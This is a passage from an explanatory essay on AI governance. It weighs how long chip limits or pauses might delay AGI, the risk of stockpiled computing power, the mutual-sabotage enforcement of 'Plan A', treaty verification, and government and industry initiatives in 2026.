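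| Delay if current methods are central | *w* = 20% | *w* = 50% | *w* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 2.6 years | 5 years | 7.4 years |
| 3 years | 1.4 years | 2 years | 2.6 years |

A sceptic who expects an early limit and a firm believer who expects a late one both get 2.6 years. The timing of government action can therefore matter as much as which view governments hold.

The average delay can also mislead. At even odds it is five years, but the limit would bring a delay of either nine years or one. A safety programme that needs five years to be useful would have a 50% chance of enough time, or only 20% by the sceptic's odds.

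The calculation leaves out the economic cost. A chip limit would hold back medical research, education and ordinary business whichever view is right, so each expected year of delay costs almost twice as much on the sceptic's view as on the other. In a discussion at Astral Codex Ten, one reader said that slowing AI would make the world worse for no reason, because AI might be our best answer to falling birth rates and productivity. Another replied that even without superintelligence, competition could push people out of power or concentrate power in a few hands. The first reader's objection matters more or less depending on how great the danger is, which the calculation also leaves out.

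It also assumes that other countries join. According to Scher and colleagues, an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China that wasn't enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. If rivals stay out, the nine years in the first row could shrink to less than one. A halt in building new data centres would shrink the American lead less than a halt in training. One participant in a discussion of Senator Sanders's proposal noted that the United States had about five times as much AI computing power as China in mid-2025, so its companies might stay ahead for some time with the chips they already had.

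### What happens when a limit ends

A limit can make the period after it more dangerous if unused computing power builds up while it is in force. The nine-year example avoids most of this problem because the number of chips stops growing. A ban on large training runs would not avoid it if factories could keep producing chips.

Plan A carries this risk to an extreme, because it slows software but lets hardware grow. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares the chips to dry wood stacked near a fire. On the project's own figures, the world's AI computing power would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. The essay also uses an estimate that ten times the computing power would make a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster. By 2040 the speed-up would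 be

5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625

An improvement that would have taken a year could then take about 14 hours. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess, a threefold speed-up for each tenfold increase, which would still reduce a year to four or five days.

The project would address this by keeping each side able to destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement fails. As Forethought describes it, the United States would build nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted message from the other country.

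Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. In a nuclear stand-off, fear of retaliation keeps the peace by holding each side back. Here the same fear would stop a government from punishing a cheat, since it would lose its own data centres in return. The order would also be very hard to give because the government might have to decide within days, on the evidence of a suspicious training run, and because destroying the chip factories and robots that could replace the data centres would wreck much of the economy.

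Forethought leans towards doing the reverse at first, freezing hardware and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this proved wrong, but they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion prefers a similar plan and guesses that heavy restrictions on chip supply alone could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years. The participant gave no calculation for this estimate, which is far higher than the model's nine years.

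On the irrelevance view, the reversed plan has the same mixed effects as any other chip limit. It would leave a new kind of AI with fewer chips to copy itself onto, but it would also give researchers more reason to look for such an AI.

### What the time is for

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander advises readers to ask whether a politician who proposes a data-centre ban has any idea where it should lead. A delay has little value if nobody uses it. The usual plan is for researchers to spend it working out how to make advanced AI safe, but what they should work on depends on how AGI will be built. Much current safety research involves reading the reasoning that LLMs write out before they answer. A brain-like program might not write out any readable reasoning, so ten more years of that research could leave researchers poorly prepared for it.

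The reader who wanted penalties for sharing advanced methods made a related argument for chip limits. He said scarce chips would slow the large companies but not the theorists whose safety work he trusts, such as Byrnes, because they hardly use computing power. This is true, but chip limits would also do little to slow the theorists he fears most, since they don't need many chips either.

Some people would use a delay to make humanity wiser. One commenter argued for raising human intelligence before anyone builds a superintelligence. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that doing this for most of the world would take more than 30 years, and probably more than 60. None of the delays in the table is nearly that long.

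### Preparing for both early and late AGI

Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, but he thinks governments should prepare for both early and late dates. He thinks people take the wrong lesson from the uncertainty. A minister who hears that AGI could arrive in two years or in twenty may feel free to assume whichever is more convenient. Ord compares the situation to that of a town near a volcano. If some experts say the volcano could erupt within a year and others say it could take ten years or more, the town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon. It should also start on earthworks that could divert the lava if there is time to finish them. He thinks governments currently give far too little attention to the early dates.

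He would divide the work among different people. Those who can achieve something this year should do so, while others build institutions, negotiate treaties or start careers in government that will matter in ten years. A five-year project may lose half its expected value because AGI could arrive first, but if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one, it would still be expected to do five times as much.

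Ord's own list includes a verifiable agreement between the United States and China and a moratorium on superintelligence. He prefers a moratorium to a pause because people expect a pause to end by itself, whereas somebody has to make the case for lifting a moratorium. He recognises that a moratorium could backfire if chips accumulated or many companies waited just below the limit, ready to race. Governments could reduce that risk by also limiting the machines that make chips. He responds to the objection that nobody could verify such a deal by saying that few people have spent even a full day thinking about it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union found that they could cut bombers in half on the runway, where the other side could see them from above. The United States and China might similarly destroy equal numbers of AI chips.

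Byrnes also wants researchers to regard some work as plainly wrong. Scientists could probably clone people by now, but hardly anyone wants to, so nobody needs to inspect every laboratory. Of everything on his list, such a norm is the most likely to influence a theorist with a laptop, but only if the theorist realises where the work is leading. Many of the researchers he worries about believe they are making AI safer.

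### Are costly measures justified if AGI is distant?

Narayanan and Kapoor object that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. If AGI is 40 years away, a strict treaty signed now would give up decades of benefits, and voters might lose patience with it long before it was needed. Governments would also have used up trust they could have relied on later.

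People who favour a halt reply by citing the stakes. Ord points out that a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. By the same arithmetic, a treaty that lowered the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point would save an expected 8 million lives, which could justify a large economic loss. But the stakes, however high, support a treaty only if it lowers the chance, and it won't do that if AGI comes from a program it can't reach. This may be the sceptic's best objection to a chip treaty, and it is just as strong if AGI is near.

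One compromise is to adopt the less demanding measures now and wait for clearer signs before adopting the more demanding ones. Barnett's list fits this approach well. The compromise assumes there will be time between the signs and AGI. Negotiators took about three years to agree on the 1968 nuclear treaty, which came into force two years later, while Byrnes expects at most two years between the new method's first impressive result and superintelligence. Waiting is reasonable on the central view, but on Byrnes's view it amounts to deciding not to act. Someone who takes both views seriously has reason to negotiate the text of an agreement now, even if no government is ready to sign it.

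### What governments and companies did in 2026

Senator Sanders's draft bill would stop companies from building new data centres but leave existing ones alone. A group working on a new paradigm could legally continue, and even a company that wanted to test a new method at large scale could use the chips it already had.

In the weeks after *AI 2040* appeared in July, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Kokotajlo, summarising it for Lawfare, said they wanted governments to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate the slowdown with other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed the idea, which he found encouraging because it suggested the companies no longer insisted on Plan D. He also regrets that nothing important happens in his own scenario until the United States and China reach a deal, and he now thinks serious American regulation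 would make a deal more likely. The letter concerns the pace of AI in general, so a law based on it could cover new paradigms, but the letter itself is not binding.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as a voluntary promise by each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. If one of the six companies discovered a new paradigm, its auditor might learn of it early, provided the audit covered research as well as finished models. Universities and smaller companies are outside the accord, as is Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, which is looking for a different method and won't describe it in public.

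A few days earlier, after a meeting between Trump and President Xi, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China on superintelligence. Reuters (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. The dialogue doesn't limit chips, training or research, and the incident channel would be useful mainly after something had gone wrong. But the two governments can put any subject on the agenda, including work that needs no data centre, so of the four initiatives, this one could most easily be extended to cover a new paradigm if either side raised it.
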